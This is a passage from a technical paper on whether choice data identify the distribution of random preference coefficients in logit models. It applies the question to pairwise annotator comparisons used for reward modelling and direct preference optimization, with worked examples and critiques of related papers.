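Lin credits the example to Heyde, who in 1963 was the first to state it in terms of probability, and traces the phenomenon to Stieltjes in 1894. Berg and Pedersen (2026), in *On the entropy of the log-normal distribution*, credit Stieltjes with the family itself. They also note that the proof works for negative whole-number powers, so E[1/β] is the same for every member of the family. This matters for demand studies, which commonly measure what a feature is worth in money by dividing its coefficient by the price coefficient β. If everyone has the same coefficient on the feature, the average of this ratio depends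 on E[1/β], so it is also the same for every member.

The populations themselves look very different. With ε = 1, people cluster around coefficients of 0.47, 1.28 and 3.49, and the density is zero at 0.78 and 2.12. The share with a coefficient between 1 and 1.65 is 31%, compared with 19% under the log-normal. A population can even consist of separate types. Suppose β takes only the values eᵏ, for every integer k, with probabilities proportional to exp(−k²/2). About 40% of people then have a coefficient of exactly 1, 24% have 0.37, 24% have 2.72, 5% have 0.14 and 5% have 7.39. Completing the square in the same way shows that this population also has the log-normal's moments. Lin cites a general theorem that an indeterminate list of moments always belongs to infinitely many continuous distributions and infinitely many discrete ones.

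The log-normal does not have the highest entropy among distributions with the same moments, so we can't single it out by maximizing entropy. Novi Inverardi and Tagliani claimed in 2024 that it did have the highest entropy, but Berg and Pedersen disproved this with a member of the family above, for which ε is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ and the entropy is larger by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶.

Krein's condition makes it possible to detect indeterminacy without finding a competitor. For a positive coefficient with a positive density and finite moments, it says that the distribution is indeterminate if

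∫₀^∞ −ln f(y²) / (1 + y²) dy < ∞

The integral is finite when the density does not fall too fast. For the log-normal, the numerator is ½ ln(2π) + 2 ln y + 2(ln y)², which grows far more slowly than 1 + y², and the integral is about 9.2. Krein's condition is also sufficient but not necessary. However, Lin shows that exactly one of the two conditions holds for densities whose tails fall regularly enough, so for these densities checking them is enough to tell whether the moments determine the distribution.

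### Identification without the moments

The moment proof therefore fails for a log-normal coefficient. Identification may still hold, because choice shares contain more information than their derivatives at zero.

Suppose two options are identical except that one is cheaper by x. The share of people who choose the cheaper one is P(x) = E[σ(xβ)], which rises from one half towards one as x grows. The log-normal and every other distribution with the same moments give P the same derivatives of every order at x = 0. They would therefore have to give the same P near zero if the Taylor series there converged, but it diverges because the pth coefficient of the series for σ shrinks only about as fast as π⁻ᵖ, while the pth moment grows like exp(p²/2).

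P is, however, analytic at every x > 0, for any distribution of a positive β. The logistic function has singularities only on the imaginary axis, at odd multiples of πi. If we rotate x slightly off the real line, xβ rotates by the same angle for every person, so it stays away from the imaginary axis no matter how large β is. The choice shares over any interval of positive price gaps, even a short one, therefore determine P at every x > 0.

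To get from the curve to the distribution, take the share who choose the dearer option, 1 − P(x) = E[1/(1 + exp(xβ))], multiply by x^(s−1) and integrate. Substituting u = xβ separates β from the integral:

∫₀^∞ x^(s−1) (1 − P(x)) dx = E[β^(−s)] ∫₀^∞ u^(s−1)/(1 + eᵘ) du = E[β^(−s)] Γ(s) η(s)

Here Γ is the gamma function and η(s) = 1 − 2^(−s) + 3^(−s) − … is the Dirichlet eta function. The last step expands 1/(1 + eᵘ) as e^(−u) − e^(−2u) + e^(−3u) − … and integrates each term, using Γ(s)n^(−s) for the integral of u^(s−1)e^(−nu). We can check the formula for s = 1 when everyone has β = 2. The left side is the area under 1/(1 + e^(2x)), which is ½ ln 2. The right side is the same, because E[1/β] is ½, Γ(1) is 1 and η(1) is ln 2.

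Whole-number values of s give negative whole-number moments, and these are the same for all of Heyde's family. So we need other values, and complex ones are the most useful. Put s = c + iτ with c > 0. Dividing the left side by Γ(s)η(s) then gives

E[β^(−c) exp(−iτ ln β)]

As τ varies, this is the Fourier transform of the distribution of ln β, with each person weighted by β^(−c). The transform determines this weighted distribution, and dividing out the known weight gives the distribution of ln β. The eta function is zero at isolated points, but the transform is continuous, so we can fill in its values there from nearby points.

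This version requires E[β^(−c)] to be finite for some c > 0, which means that not too many people may be almost indifferent to price. The log-normal meets the requirement for every c. We can also avoid it by using the slope of P, because

∫₀^∞ x^(iτ) P′(x) dx = E[exp(−iτ ln β)] Γ(1 + iτ) η(iτ)

The integral always converges because P′ is positive and its total area is one half. The factor Γ(1 + iτ)η(iτ) is never zero. P therefore identifies a distribution of positive coefficients without any assumption about its moments.

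The same calculation covers the setting of the 2009 theorem, with J inside options, J ≥ 2, and coefficients of either sign. Move the features of one option along a line through zero, x = tv. Its share depends only on the single number v′β, and it is analytic for t > 0 and for t < 0. Each half of the curve gives one equation, in which the unknowns are the transforms for the people with positive v′β and for those with negative v′β. If g is the link, the coefficients in these equations are

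A(s) = ∫₀^∞ uˢ g′(u) du and B(s) = ∫₀^∞ uˢ g′(−u) du

and the pair has a unique solution unless A² = B². At s = 0 they are J/(J + 1) and 1/(J + 1), which differ, so A² can equal B² only at isolated points. This gives the distribution of v′β. An open set around zero contains a piece of every line, so we learn the distribution of every weighted sum and, by the Cramér–Wold theorem, F itself. With J = 1 the link is symmetric, A equals B everywhere and the two equations are the same equation. That is why the calculation with two options had to assume that β is positive.

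So the conclusion of the theorem holds for a log-normal coefficient, and even for a Student-t one. But this argument relies more heavily on the logistic shape of the noise than the moment proof does, because it continues P from a small interval to arbitrarily large x, and the continuation is correct only if the formula for the noise is exactly right. Allen and Rehbeck leave the noise unspecified, so they have no known A and B to divide by, and their step from moments to F still requires that the moments determine F.

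### Published results that use intercepts

The closest published argument is in Wang (2020), *Identifying the Distribution of Random Coefficients in BLP Demand Models*, which studies market shares when each product has an intercept δ that raises its utility by the same amount for everyone and varies between markets. With one product, the share is E[σ(δ + xβ)]. Its slope in δ is the average of the logistic density at δ + xβ, which is a convolution of that density with the distribution of xβ. Dividing the Fourier transform of the slope by that of the logistic density therefore recovers the distribution of xβ, and hence of β if x is not zero. Wang proves this for any number of products and places no restriction on moments. The derivation above uses the same method in logarithms, because x multiplies β and so ln x adds to ln β just as δ adds to xβ.

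Wang's model also lets each person have a private intercept for each product. The smoothing argument then recovers only the distribution of the sum of xβ and this intercept. If β and the intercept are independent, a second value of x is enough to separate them, and in the leading case two different price vectors identify both distributions. Without independence, this can fail. Wang's counterexample has one product and a jointly normal coefficient and intercept, both with mean zero. Two prices give two variances of the sum, but the model has three unknowns: the variance of the coefficient, the variance of the intercept and their covariance.

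Iaria and Wang (2024), in *Real Analytic Discrete Choice Models of Demand*, prove that the choice probabilities are analytic in the intercepts for every distribution of coefficients. Bajari and colleagues had proved this only for bounded coefficients, which excluded the normal and the log-normal. For the probabilities to be analytic in the features as well, Iaria and Wang assume that E|β|ᵏ grows no faster than Aᵏ for some constant A. This bounds the coefficients, since the kth root of E|β|ᵏ approaches the largest value that |β| can take. Their restriction is consistent with the derivation above, where P is analytic in x for x > 0 but not at zero. With several features, analyticity can also fail away from zero, because two very large coefficients can cancel in x′β. Varying x along one line through zero at a time avoids this.

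Variation in intercepts also solves a problem from the previous section, where length and squared length could not vary separately. Iaria and Wang need only one menu on which the features of the options are linearly independent. For example, two responses with lengths 1 and 2 have squared lengths 1 and 4, so the joint distribution of β₁ + β₂ and 2β₁ + 4β₂ determines that of β₁ and β₂. Preference data lack this intercept. A developer would need a way to make a response more attractive by the same amount to every annotator, and to vary that amount over an open range.

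### Why the competing distributions are still hard to distinguish

Heyde's distributions give different choice probabilities from the log-normal, but only very slightly. With ε = 1, the largest gap is 0.015 percentage points on a share of 93.0%, at a price difference of about 4.2. Reaching two standard errors would take about 11 million choices at that price difference. For the population made up of separate types, the gap is only a little larger, at about 0.03 points.

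The convolution explains this. The logistic curve rises slowly when plotted against ln x. A person's probability of choosing the cheaper option goes from 55% to 95% as ln x increases by 2.7, but the clusters in Heyde's population are only 1 apart in ln β. At any price difference, the people on the rising part of the curve therefore span several clusters and gaps, and the surpluses and shortfalls nearly cancel.

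The cancellation depends on the spread of tastes. If ln β has mean zero and variance s², the sine must be sin(2π ln β/s²) for the moments to agree, which puts the clusters s² apart in ln β. With a standard deviation of 2, the distance is 4, which is wider than the range over which the logistic curve rises. The largest gap between the two populations' choice probabilities is about 3.5 percentage points, and about 600 choices would be enough to detect it. The two populations share all their moments, and their choice probabilities have identical derivatives at a price difference of zero, but they are easy to tell apart from choices at moderate price differences.

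Conversely, fine detail can be invisible in choice data even when the moments determine the distribution. If we added narrow ripples to a bounded distribution, its moments would change, but the logistic curve would smooth the ripples away just as thoroughly.

### Plausible tails for reward coefficients

A log-normal coefficient makes sense only for a feature that everyone values in the same direction. For features that some people like and others dislike, such as length, the usual choice is a normal distribution, which satisfies Carleman's condition.

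Bounded coefficients also satisfy the Carleman condition, even if we don't know the bound. Annotators' behaviour gives us a reason to assume a bound. When two responses differ by one unit of a feature and in nothing else, an annotator with a coefficient of 6.9 picks the response with less of the feature about once in a thousand comparisons. With a coefficient of 20, the rate is about once in 500 million. People misread and click the wrong button far more often than that, so a reward coefficient of 20 is hard to believe for a feature with a typical spread of one unit. The log-normal puts 2.7% of the population above 6.9 and 0.1% above 20.

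Some annotators may follow a strict rule, such as always choosing the shorter answer, and such a rule conflicts with a bound on the coefficient. No finite coefficient produces this behaviour, because any finite coefficient gives choices close to 50–50 when the difference in length is small enough. If 5% of annotators followed this rule and the rest followed the logit, the share preferring the longer answer would approach 47.5% as the difference shrank to zero. A random-coefficient logit without an intercept can't reproduce this with any F.

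If a coefficient is the product of several independent influences, its tails are heavier than theirs. Lin's results imply that the product of two independent mean-zero normal variables is determined by its moments, but the product of three is not. *New Sufficient Conditions for Moment-determinacy via Probability Density Tails* (2025) gives a criterion that a researcher with a density in mind can check directly from its tail. The moments determine the distribution if, far enough out, moving from β to β plus a fixed multiple of ln β always cuts the density by at least some fixed fraction. A Laplace density meets this condition easily, but a log-normal density does not, because such a step hardly changes it far out in the tail.

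The choice of tail affects welfare calculations more than identification. Someone with a coefficient of 20 and someone with a coefficient of 200 make almost the same choices unless the options are very similar, but the second gains ten times as much utility from a given improvement. Under the log-normal, the 2.7% of people with coefficients above 6.9 account for about 18% of the average coefficient, and so for about 18% of the average utility gain when every response improves by one unit.

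## One pairwise comparison from each annotator

In the most common design for preference data, an annotator sees two responses and has to pick one, and no identifier links that choice to any other. However many annotators take part, we can learn only the share P(z) that prefers the first response at each feature difference z. The 2009 theorem doesn't cover this case because it requires at least two responses and an outside option.

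### Opposite tastes cancel

Two annotators with opposite coefficients, β and −β, prefer the first response with probabilities σ(β′z) and σ(−β′z) = 1 − σ(β′z). Together they cast one vote for the first response on average, whatever z is. So do two annotators who don't care about any of the features and effectively toss a coin. We can therefore replace any opposed pair with two indifferent annotators without changing the population's choice probabilities.

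In terms of the density, σ(u) − ½ is an odd function, meaning that it changes sign when u does. Split f into an even and an odd part:

f(β) = ½[f(β) + f(−β)] + ½[f(β) − f(−β)]

The even part takes the same value at β and −β, so its product with σ(β′z) − ½ integrates to zero. What remains is

P(z) = ½ + ½ ∫ [σ(β′z) − ½] [f(β) − f(−β)] dβ

The choice probabilities depend on F only through f(β) − f(−β).

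We can reach the same conclusion from the moments. The first five derivatives of σ at zero are 1/4, 0, −1/8, 0 and 1/4. The first derivatives of P at zero give the average coefficients, and the third derivatives give averages such as E[β₁³] and E[β₁β₂²]. The second derivatives are all zero, so they don't give us E[β₁²] or E[β₁β₂], and without these we can't compute the variances and covariances of tastes.

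The odd part itself can be recovered completely. Vary z along a line, z = tv, and repeat the calculation from the previous section for t > 0:

∫₀^∞ t^(iτ) (dP/dt) dt = E[sign(v′β) |v′β|^(−iτ)] Γ(1 + iτ) η(iτ)

Dividing by Γ(1 + iτ) η(iτ) gives the distribution of |v′β| among people with positive v′β minus that of |v′β| among people with negative v′β. Repeating this in every direction v determines E[sin(s′β)] for every vector s, and therefore the odd part of F. As before, z only has to vary over an open set around zero, and the moments need not exist.

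A different noise distribution would not help. If the noise terms of the two responses are independent draws from any common distribution, their difference is symmetric about zero. The link G then satisfies G(−u) = 1 − G(u), so the choice probabilities of two annotators with opposite tastes average to one half, just as they do in the logit.

### Two populations with the same data

Suppose length is the only feature. In population C, 60% of people have a coefficient of b > 0 and 40% have −b. In population D, 20% have b and 80% are indifferent. If half of D's indifferent people instead had b and half had −b, D would become C.

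| | Population C | Population D |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient b | 60% | 20% |
| Coefficient 0 | none | 80% |
| Coefficient −b | 40% | none |
| Share preferring the longer answer at bz = 1 | 54.6% | 54.6% |
| Share at bz = 2 | 57.6% | 57.6% |
| Share at bz = 4 | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| Average gain when every answer is one unit longer | 0.2b | 0.2b |
| Further average gain if only those who like it get the longer answer | 0.4b | 0 |

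At bz = 2, the share in C is 0.6 × 0.881 + 0.4 × 0.119 = 0.576, and in D it is 0.2 × 0.881 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.576. At any z, the share in both populations is ½ + 0.2(σ(bz) − ½).

In D, nobody objects to longer answers, so a developer who sees 57.6% would be roughly right to conclude that people mildly prefer them and that lengthening answers is safe. In C, however, two people in five dislike the change as strongly as the others like it.

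The last row of the table follows a general formula. With one feature, the value of personalisation is (E|β| − |E[β]|)/2, which is the average gain from serving each person their preferred version of a one-unit change rather than applying the better single policy to everyone. The data determine E[β], which is an odd moment, but not E|β| in general, because |β| is an even function. The value of personalisation is therefore not determined in general either.

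Any coefficient distribution symmetric about zero gives P(z) = ½ for every z. Choices are therefore 50/50 whether the population is indifferent, is evenly divided between strong and opposite tastes, or has normally distributed coefficients with mean zero and any variance.

### Which populations fit

Let q(β) = f(β) − f(−β), and let M be the integral of q over the region where it is positive. A density fits a given P exactly when it is the sum of the positive part of q, which accounts for a share M of the population, and any remainder of size 1 − M that is symmetric about zero.

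For C and D, M is 0.2, so the data leave 80% of the population free. The share who dislike longer answers can be anything from 0 to 40%. If we assume that nobody is exactly indifferent, exactly 40% dislike longer answers, but their dislike may be arbitrarily weak or strong. The data therefore put no upper limit on the gain from personalisation.

When M is 1, there is no remainder and only one distribution fits. In Population B from the first section, for example, 80% of people have a coefficient of 2 and 20% have −3. Nobody has −2 or 3, so nothing cancels, and exact pairwise data would be enough to recover both groups and their sizes. Identification in the general sense still fails, because it requires every distribution in the class to be recoverable.

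Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove this general failure as a lemma in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. They consider a population in which half the people have coefficients β and half have −β, so each option in every comparison is chosen 50% of the time. Since this is true for every β, many distributions share the same choice probabilities. They also claim that binary comparisons are "fundamentally insufficient for learning diverse user preferences", however large the data set. The lemma doesn't support a claim that broad, since population B is diverse and pairwise data determine its distribution of tastes.

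They also simulated the case in the lemma. They used phrases from a personality inventory, each scored −1, 0 or +1 on one of five traits, and three invented personalities that weigh the traits differently. 30% of the simulated users have weights (3, 0, 2, 0, −2.5), another 30% have the opposite weights, and the remaining 40% have weights (0, 2, 0, 2, 0). Each user makes one choice. By the cancellation argument, the choice probabilities are the same as if 40% of users had the third personality and the other 60% were indifferent.

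Chidambaram and colleagues then ran their algorithm, EM-DPO, which alternates between estimating each user's type and training a separate language model for each type. With pairwise choices, its accuracy was 51.5% and 55.0% for the two opposed groups and 65.1% for the third. Models trained with the true group labels reached 76.0%, 77.3% and 71.0%. The small excess over 50% for the opposed groups is weak evidence that the algorithm learned anything about them, because the evaluation matched each group with whichever trained model suited it best, and a model that does badly for one opposed group tends to do well for the other. Chidambaram and colleagues' remedy is to offer three responses instead of two.

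### Assuming independent coefficients

Bajari and colleagues were aware of the problem in 2009 and proposed to restore identification by assuming that a person's coefficients are statistically independent of one another. Odd moments can then supply the even ones. For example, E[β₁β₂²] is a third-order moment, so the data reveal it, and under independence it equals E[β₁]E[β₂²]. Hence

E[β₂²] = E[β₁β₂²] / E[β₁]

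The formula divides by E[β₁], so it fails when the average coefficient on the other feature is zero. We can sometimes use a higher odd moment instead, such as E[β₁³], but if β₁ is symmetric about zero, all of its odd moments are zero.

This leads to a counterexample to the proposal as Bajari and colleagues state it. Give populations C and D a second feature, the number of sources cited, and let its coefficient be normal with mean zero and independent of the coefficient on length. Both populations now satisfy the independence assumption. The odd part of the joint distribution is

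f₁(β₁)f₂(β₂) − f₁(−β₁)f₂(−β₂) = f₂(β₂)[f₁(β₁) − f₁(−β₁)]

because f₂ is symmetric. It depends on f₁ only through the odd part of f₁, which is the same for C and D, so the two populations still give identical data. Independence identifies the whole distribution only if at least two coefficients are asymmetric about zero. If exactly one is, we can use it to recover the distributions of all the others, but not its own. With a single feature, independence has no content and the assumption can't help at all.

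Independence is also a strong assumption about people. In an earlier example, the majority had coefficients of 2 on length and 1 on sources, while the minority had −3 and 4. For that population, E[β₁β₂²] is 0.8 × 2 × 1 + 0.2 × (−3) × 16 = −8, and E[β₁] is 1. The formula would therefore give an average of −8 for β₂², which is impossible. That result would show that the assumption is false, but a milder dependence could produce a wrong answer that looks plausible.

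In the abstract of the 2012 article, Bajari and colleagues make the narrower claim that they identify the distribution in the multinomial logit. Chidambaram and colleagues restate the article's theorem for three or more options.

### A feature that everyone values

A more natural way to rule out cancellation is to assume that opposed pairs don't exist. Suppose we know a weighted sum of the coefficients, c′β, that is positive for everyone. This assumption, called the half-space condition, confines the coefficients to one side of a plane through zero. If β is on that side, −β is on the other, where the density is zero. So f(β) = f(β) − f(−β) wherever c′β > 0, and the odd part determines the whole distribution.

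Economists have used this condition for binary choices since the 1990s. According to Bajari and colleagues, Ichimura and Thompson (1998) identified the joint distribution of the coefficients and the noise when one coefficient is positive for everyone and every feature has unlimited range. Gautier and Kitamura later gave a simpler estimator and equivalent identification arguments for the same model. With logistic noise, by the argument above, a small open set of feature differences is enough to identify the distribution of the coefficients under the half-space condition.

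The condition can hold for one feature and help us learn about another. Suppose everyone in C and D has a coefficient of 1 on factual accuracy, and their tastes for length are as before. Let one response be longer, with bz = 2, and also more accurate by one unit. The share that prefers it is

- in C, 0.6 × σ(3) + 0.4 × σ(−1) = 67.9%
- in D, 0.2 × σ(3) + 0.8 × σ(1) = 77.5%

When the more accurate response is also the longer one, fewer than a hundred comparisons could distinguish population C from population D. In D, the 80% who don't care about length mostly choose the more accurate response. In C, 40% dislike length so much that most of them choose the shorter, less accurate one. The developer needs pairs that differ in both features, because C and D give identical answers when only one feature differs.

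Accuracy, following the user's instructions and correct spelling are reasonable candidates for a feature that everyone values, whereas length, tone, humour and political slant are not. Even accuracy can fail this condition. An annotator who never checks facts has a coefficient of zero on accuracy, and among such annotators, the preferences of those who like length and those who dislike it can cancel as before. An annotator who misreads the instructions and picks the worse response has a negative coefficient.

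A developer can partly check whether everyone values accuracy. If everyone does, the share that prefers the more accurate response must approach 100% as the gap in accuracy widens and everything else stays equal. If the share levels off at 95%, between 5% and 10% of annotators don't have a positive coefficient on accuracy. The figure is 5% if they all prefer inaccurate answers and 10% if they are all indifferent. A developer whose responses never differ much in accuracy can't run this check, because annotators with very small positive coefficients would choose almost the same way as annotators with coefficients of zero.

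A tendency to pick the response on the left could also distinguish C from D, as accuracy can, if it had the same strength for everyone. Suppose this position effect adds 0.2 to the utility of the left-hand response. At bz = 2, with the longer response on the left, C gives 59.7% and D gives 62.0%, a difference that would reach two standard errors with about 1,800 comparisons. The developer must record which response was on the left, because averaging over the two orders restores the symmetry and removes the difference. The assumption that everyone has the same position effect is hard to defend, though, since careless annotators probably rely on position more than careful ones do.

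Intercepts may also explain an apparent conflict in the literature. Kim lists the binary logit among the identified models, and the logistic curve meets his key condition because it is analytic. But C and D still give the same choice probabilities, so that condition alone can't be enough. Identification also requires something that breaks the symmetry, which a known, nonzero intercept would generally do. Wang's result for a single product, described in the previous section, likewise relies on an intercept that varies.

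### Why a normal distribution seems to solve the problem

Applied researchers fit mixed logits to binary choices all the time, and the software usually reports both a mean and a standard deviation. If β is normal with mean μ and standard deviation s, the odd moments are enough to find both:

E[β] = μ and E[β³] = μ³ + 3μs²

so s² = (E[β³] − μ³)/(3μ) whenever μ isn't zero. Within the normal family, then, the data do determine the distribution. At μ = 0 the formula breaks down and every s gives coin tosses. When μ is close to zero, s is very sensitive to small errors in the data.

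The estimate of s, however, comes from the assumed normal shape. A normal distribution with mean 1 and variance 4 puts 31% of people below zero. It gives the same choice probabilities as a population in which 62% are indifferent and the rest have positive coefficients with density f(β) − f(−β), where f is the normal density. The conclusion that a large minority dislike long answers therefore comes from the researcher's choice of the normal, and the data are equally consistent with nobody disliking them.

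Fitting a normal distribution to C and D shows the same effect. The normal that matches their first and third moments has a mean of 0.2b and a standard deviation of 0.57b, and it puts 36% of people below zero. This is close to the true share for C, which is 40%, but badly wrong for D, where the share is zero. No diagnostic that uses only these comparisons could distinguish C from D.

*A Simple Nonparametric Approach to Estimating the Distribution of Random Coefficients* (Fox, Kim and Yang, 2016) studies a method that fixes a grid of possible coefficients and estimates only the share of people at each grid point. On the grid −b, 0, b, the three logit curves are σ(−bz), ½ and σ(bz). The outer two always add up to twice the middle one, so moving equal shares from the outer points to the middle one doesn't change the least squares fit, and the shares for C and D fit equally well. The proof that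 the method converges to the true distribution assumes identification, which fails here. A grid with only positive coefficients would remove the ambiguity, but only because the researcher imposes the half-space condition by choosing it.

### What a single fitted reward recovers

In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) analyse the standard practice of fitting one Bradley–Terry reward to pooled comparisons. They do not assume that a true reward exists. They define the preference information in the data as the conditional preference distribution, which is the probability, for each pair of responses, that one beats the other. For our anonymous annotators, this is P(z).

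A Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce these probabilities exactly only if each response y has a positive number h(y) such that the odds of y beating y′ are h(y)/h(y′). The odds must therefore multiply along a chain of responses. Suppose three responses have lengths 0, 1 and 2, and b is 2. In both C and D, a response that is one unit longer wins 57.6% of the time, or with odds of 1.36. The odds for a difference of two units should then be 1.36², which is a share of 64.9%, but the actual share is 59.6%. No reward fits all three pairs, even if it can depend on length in any way. The misfit suggests that annotators may differ, but it is identical in C and D, so we can't tell from it whether any of them object to long answers.

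Pukdee and colleagues show that when no reward fits exactly, minimising the usual loss finds the closest Bradley–Terry model. The distance it minimises is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, between the true and predicted probabilities for each pair, averaged according to how often each pair appears in the data. If the three pairs above are equally common, the fitted scores differ by 0.23 per unit, which implies shares of 55.8% at one unit and 61.4% at two. The first is lower than the true share and the second is higher. The average coefficient in both populations is 0.4, well above the fitted 0.23.

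A perfect fit doesn't show that people agree, either. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the Bradley–Terry form holds if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected responses are drawn independently from two separate distributions. A developer can arrange this by taking every preferred response from a good generator and every rejected one from a bad generator. The reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of a response's probability under the good generator to its probability under the bad one, and it would fit perfectly whatever the eventual users' tastes.

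Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that influences a verdict but is missing from the data, such as who the annotator is. They show that ordinary preference learning combines the hidden contexts by a voting rule, the Borda count, which ranks each option by its average share of wins against the others. To see why, suppose annotators compare every pair of responses to a prompt equally often and each response has its own score. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which makes each response's predicted average win rate equal to its observed one. A response with a higher score always has a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the responses by their observed win rates.

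An answer can win most comparisons and still have lower average utility. Suppose 60% of people have a coefficient of 1 on length and 40% have −3. One extra unit of length then lowers average utility by 0.6. The longer answer wins 45.8% of comparisons when the two answers differ by one unit, and 52.9% when they differ by two. A developer who collects only pairs that differ by one unit gets a fitted coefficient of −0.17. One who collects only pairs that differ by two units gets 0.06 and trains a model to write longer answers. No two people in this population have opposite coefficients, so exact values of P(z) over a range of differences would reveal both groups and the average coefficient of −0.6.

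## Extra information from each annotator: repeated comparisons, ties and response times

Populations C (60% with a coefficient of b on length, 40% with −b) and D (20% with b, 80% indifferent) give identical data when each annotator answers once. A second answer from each annotator is enough to tell the populations apart if the developer keeps an identifier that shows which two answers came from the same person.

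### Two linked answers

Let each annotator judge two pairs of responses, with feature differences z₁ and z₂. If the noise in one answer is unrelated to the noise in the other, the share of the population that prefers the first response both times is

P(z₁, z₂) = E[σ(z₁′β) σ(z₂′β)]

Differentiate once with respect to the kth component of z₁ and once with respect to the lth component of z₂. Each step brings down a coefficient and a factor of σ′(0) = 1/4, so at z₁ = z₂ = 0

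∂²P / ∂z₁(k)∂z₂(l) = E[βₖβₗ] / 16

These are the second moments that single answers can't supply. For a moment of any even order n, differentiate once in z₁ and n − 1 times in z₂. The result is the moment multiplied by σ′(0)σ⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾(0). Since n − 1 is odd and no odd derivative of σ is zero at zero, we can divide by this constant. Single answers already give every moment of odd order, so we now have all of them. Two linked comparisons therefore identify F if

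- F satisfies the Carleman condition
- β is independent of z₁ and z₂
- z₁ and z₂ jointly take all values in an open set around zero
- the two answers are independent given β.

Two answers per person are enough regardless of the number of features, although a thousand features would leave far more moments to estimate than one.

Showing each annotator the same pair twice also works, as long as z varies between annotators. An annotator with coefficients β gives two different answers with probability 2σ(z′β)[1 − σ(z′β)], which equals 2σ′(z′β). The even derivatives of this function at zero are twice the odd derivatives of σ, which are all nonzero. The rate at which annotators contradict themselves therefore determines every even moment.

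We can drop the Carleman condition by using the integral from the log-normal case. We put both differences on one line, z₁ = tv and z₂ = sv, with s > 0 fixed. Integrating over t gives the distribution of |v′β| with each person weighted by |σ(sv′β) − ½|. This weight is known and positive for everyone with v′β ≠ 0, so we can divide it out. Single answers give the odd part of the distribution of v′β, which together with the distribution of |v′β| determines the full distribution of v′β.

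The table shows what happens in C and D when bz = 2 in both comparisons and the first response is the longer one.

| Two verdicts | Same person, C | Same person, D | Two different people, C or D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both for the longer answer | 47.1% | 35.5% | 33.2% |
| One for each | 21.0% | 44.2% | 48.8% |
| Both for the shorter answer | 31.9% | 20.3% | 18.0% |

The first entry is 0.6 × 0.881² + 0.4 × 0.119² = 0.471, and the one beside it is 0.2 × 0.881² + 0.8 × 0.5² = 0.355. People in C are fairly consistent in their own answers but disagree with one another. Most people in D choose each option with probability 0.5, so they change their own answer when asked again about as often as they differ from someone else. In the middle row, fewer than 20 annotators who answer twice would be enough to separate the two populations by two standard errors.

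### How many answers per person

This contradicts a claim in the paper by Chidambaram and colleagues. According to its abstract, binary comparisons are insufficient with infinitely many users and finite data from each, and a later passage repeats this for any finite number of observations per user. But the paper's lemma covers only one answer per user. Its example is a population split evenly between β and −β, which can be distinguished from an indifferent population once each person answers the same comparison twice. If β′z = 2, people in the split population repeat their answer 79% of the time, compared with 50% for indifferent people.

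Chidambaram and colleagues also prove that many binary answers from one user identify that user's β. The log-odds of the user's choices are linear in β, so identifying it takes as many linearly independent feature differences as there are features, and the user's exact choice probability for each. With the 768 features of the smallest GPT-2, that would mean 768 different comparisons, each repeated many times, which they rightly call unrealistic. Learning F is much easier, because each person only has to contribute a little information about the population.

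In one of their own experiments, they simulated users from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with linked binary answers to 32 questions per user. EM-DPO reached accuracies of 71% to 77% in the four countries, compared with 70% to 78% for models trained with the true country labels. This is only weak support for linked answers, because a single model trained on all users reached 68% to 75%.

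### Repeating one pair many times

The two-answer result depends on features that vary and affect utility linearly. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) makes neither assumption. Each user has a separate, bounded utility for each model on each task, and the developer wants to rank the models by average utility. For a given user, task and pair, let p be the probability that the first model wins. If the user judges that pair d times, the distribution of the number of wins depends only on p, so data from many users reveal only the averages of p, p², …, pᵈ.

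The difference in utility is proportional to the log-odds of p, which have the expansion

ln(p/(1 − p)) = Σₖ [pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ]/k

With d repeats, we can estimate the first d terms without bias. If the first model wins W times, the estimate is H(W) − H(d − W), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. The remaining terms shrink exponentially in d, so the number of repeats needs to grow only with the logarithm of 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap in average utility between two models. Aiyer and Shao prove that every method needs at least this many repeats, up to a constant factor. A simpler method fits each user's utility difference within its known bounds and averages the results, but it can need a number of repeats proportional to 1/Δ².

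In the earlier example, 60% of people have a coefficient of 1 on length and 40% have −3. If one answer is two units longer than the other, its average utility is 1.2 lower, but 52.9% of verdicts favour it. Even with unlimited annotators, the estimate above would wrongly rank the longer answer higher after eight repeats of that pair, and would rank the two correctly from the ninth repeat on.

Few platforms could collect that. According to Aiyer and Shao, the chatbot-ranking site LM Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users in its January 2024 data, an average of fewer than three per user. Requiring two linked answers about different pairs is more realistic, but the developer then has to rely on the features to carry information from one pair to another.

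### Correcting direct preference optimization

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use linked answers to train a single language model for a mixed population. Their target is the average reward across user types. They show that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the types' rewards rank responses the same way for all rewards consistent with the data.

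They then prove that anonymous data can't identify the order of responses by average reward. This result treats each response's reward as a separate unknown. In a random-coefficient logit, the slope of P(z) at zero does determine the average coefficients, and this again depends on reward being linear in the features.

Shirali and colleagues prove that, even with linear features, no estimator of the usual form, which minimises an average loss over the data points, can consistently recover the variance of reward differences from anonymous answers. For example, at bz = 2 the variance is 3.84 in population C and 0.64 in population D, but a loss computed from single verdicts has the same average in both populations and therefore the same minimum.

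The variance matters because direct preference optimization (DPO) in effect replaces the average of σ(Δr), where Δr is a user's reward difference, by σ of the average. A Taylor expansion around the average difference m gives the leading correction:

E[σ(Δr)] ≈ σ(m) + ½ σ″(m) Var(Δr)

To estimate the variance, Shirali and colleagues collect pairs of verdicts, each pair from one person, and train a model J to predict the probability that both verdicts favour the second response. Its prediction for the same comparison twice, J₁, estimates E[σ(Δr)²]. Its prediction for a comparison and its reverse, J₂, estimates E[σ(Δr)(1 − σ(Δr))]. J₁ + J₂ therefore estimates E[σ(Δr)], and J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)² estimates the variance of people's choice probabilities. Dividing this by σ′(m)² gives approximately the variance of rewards.

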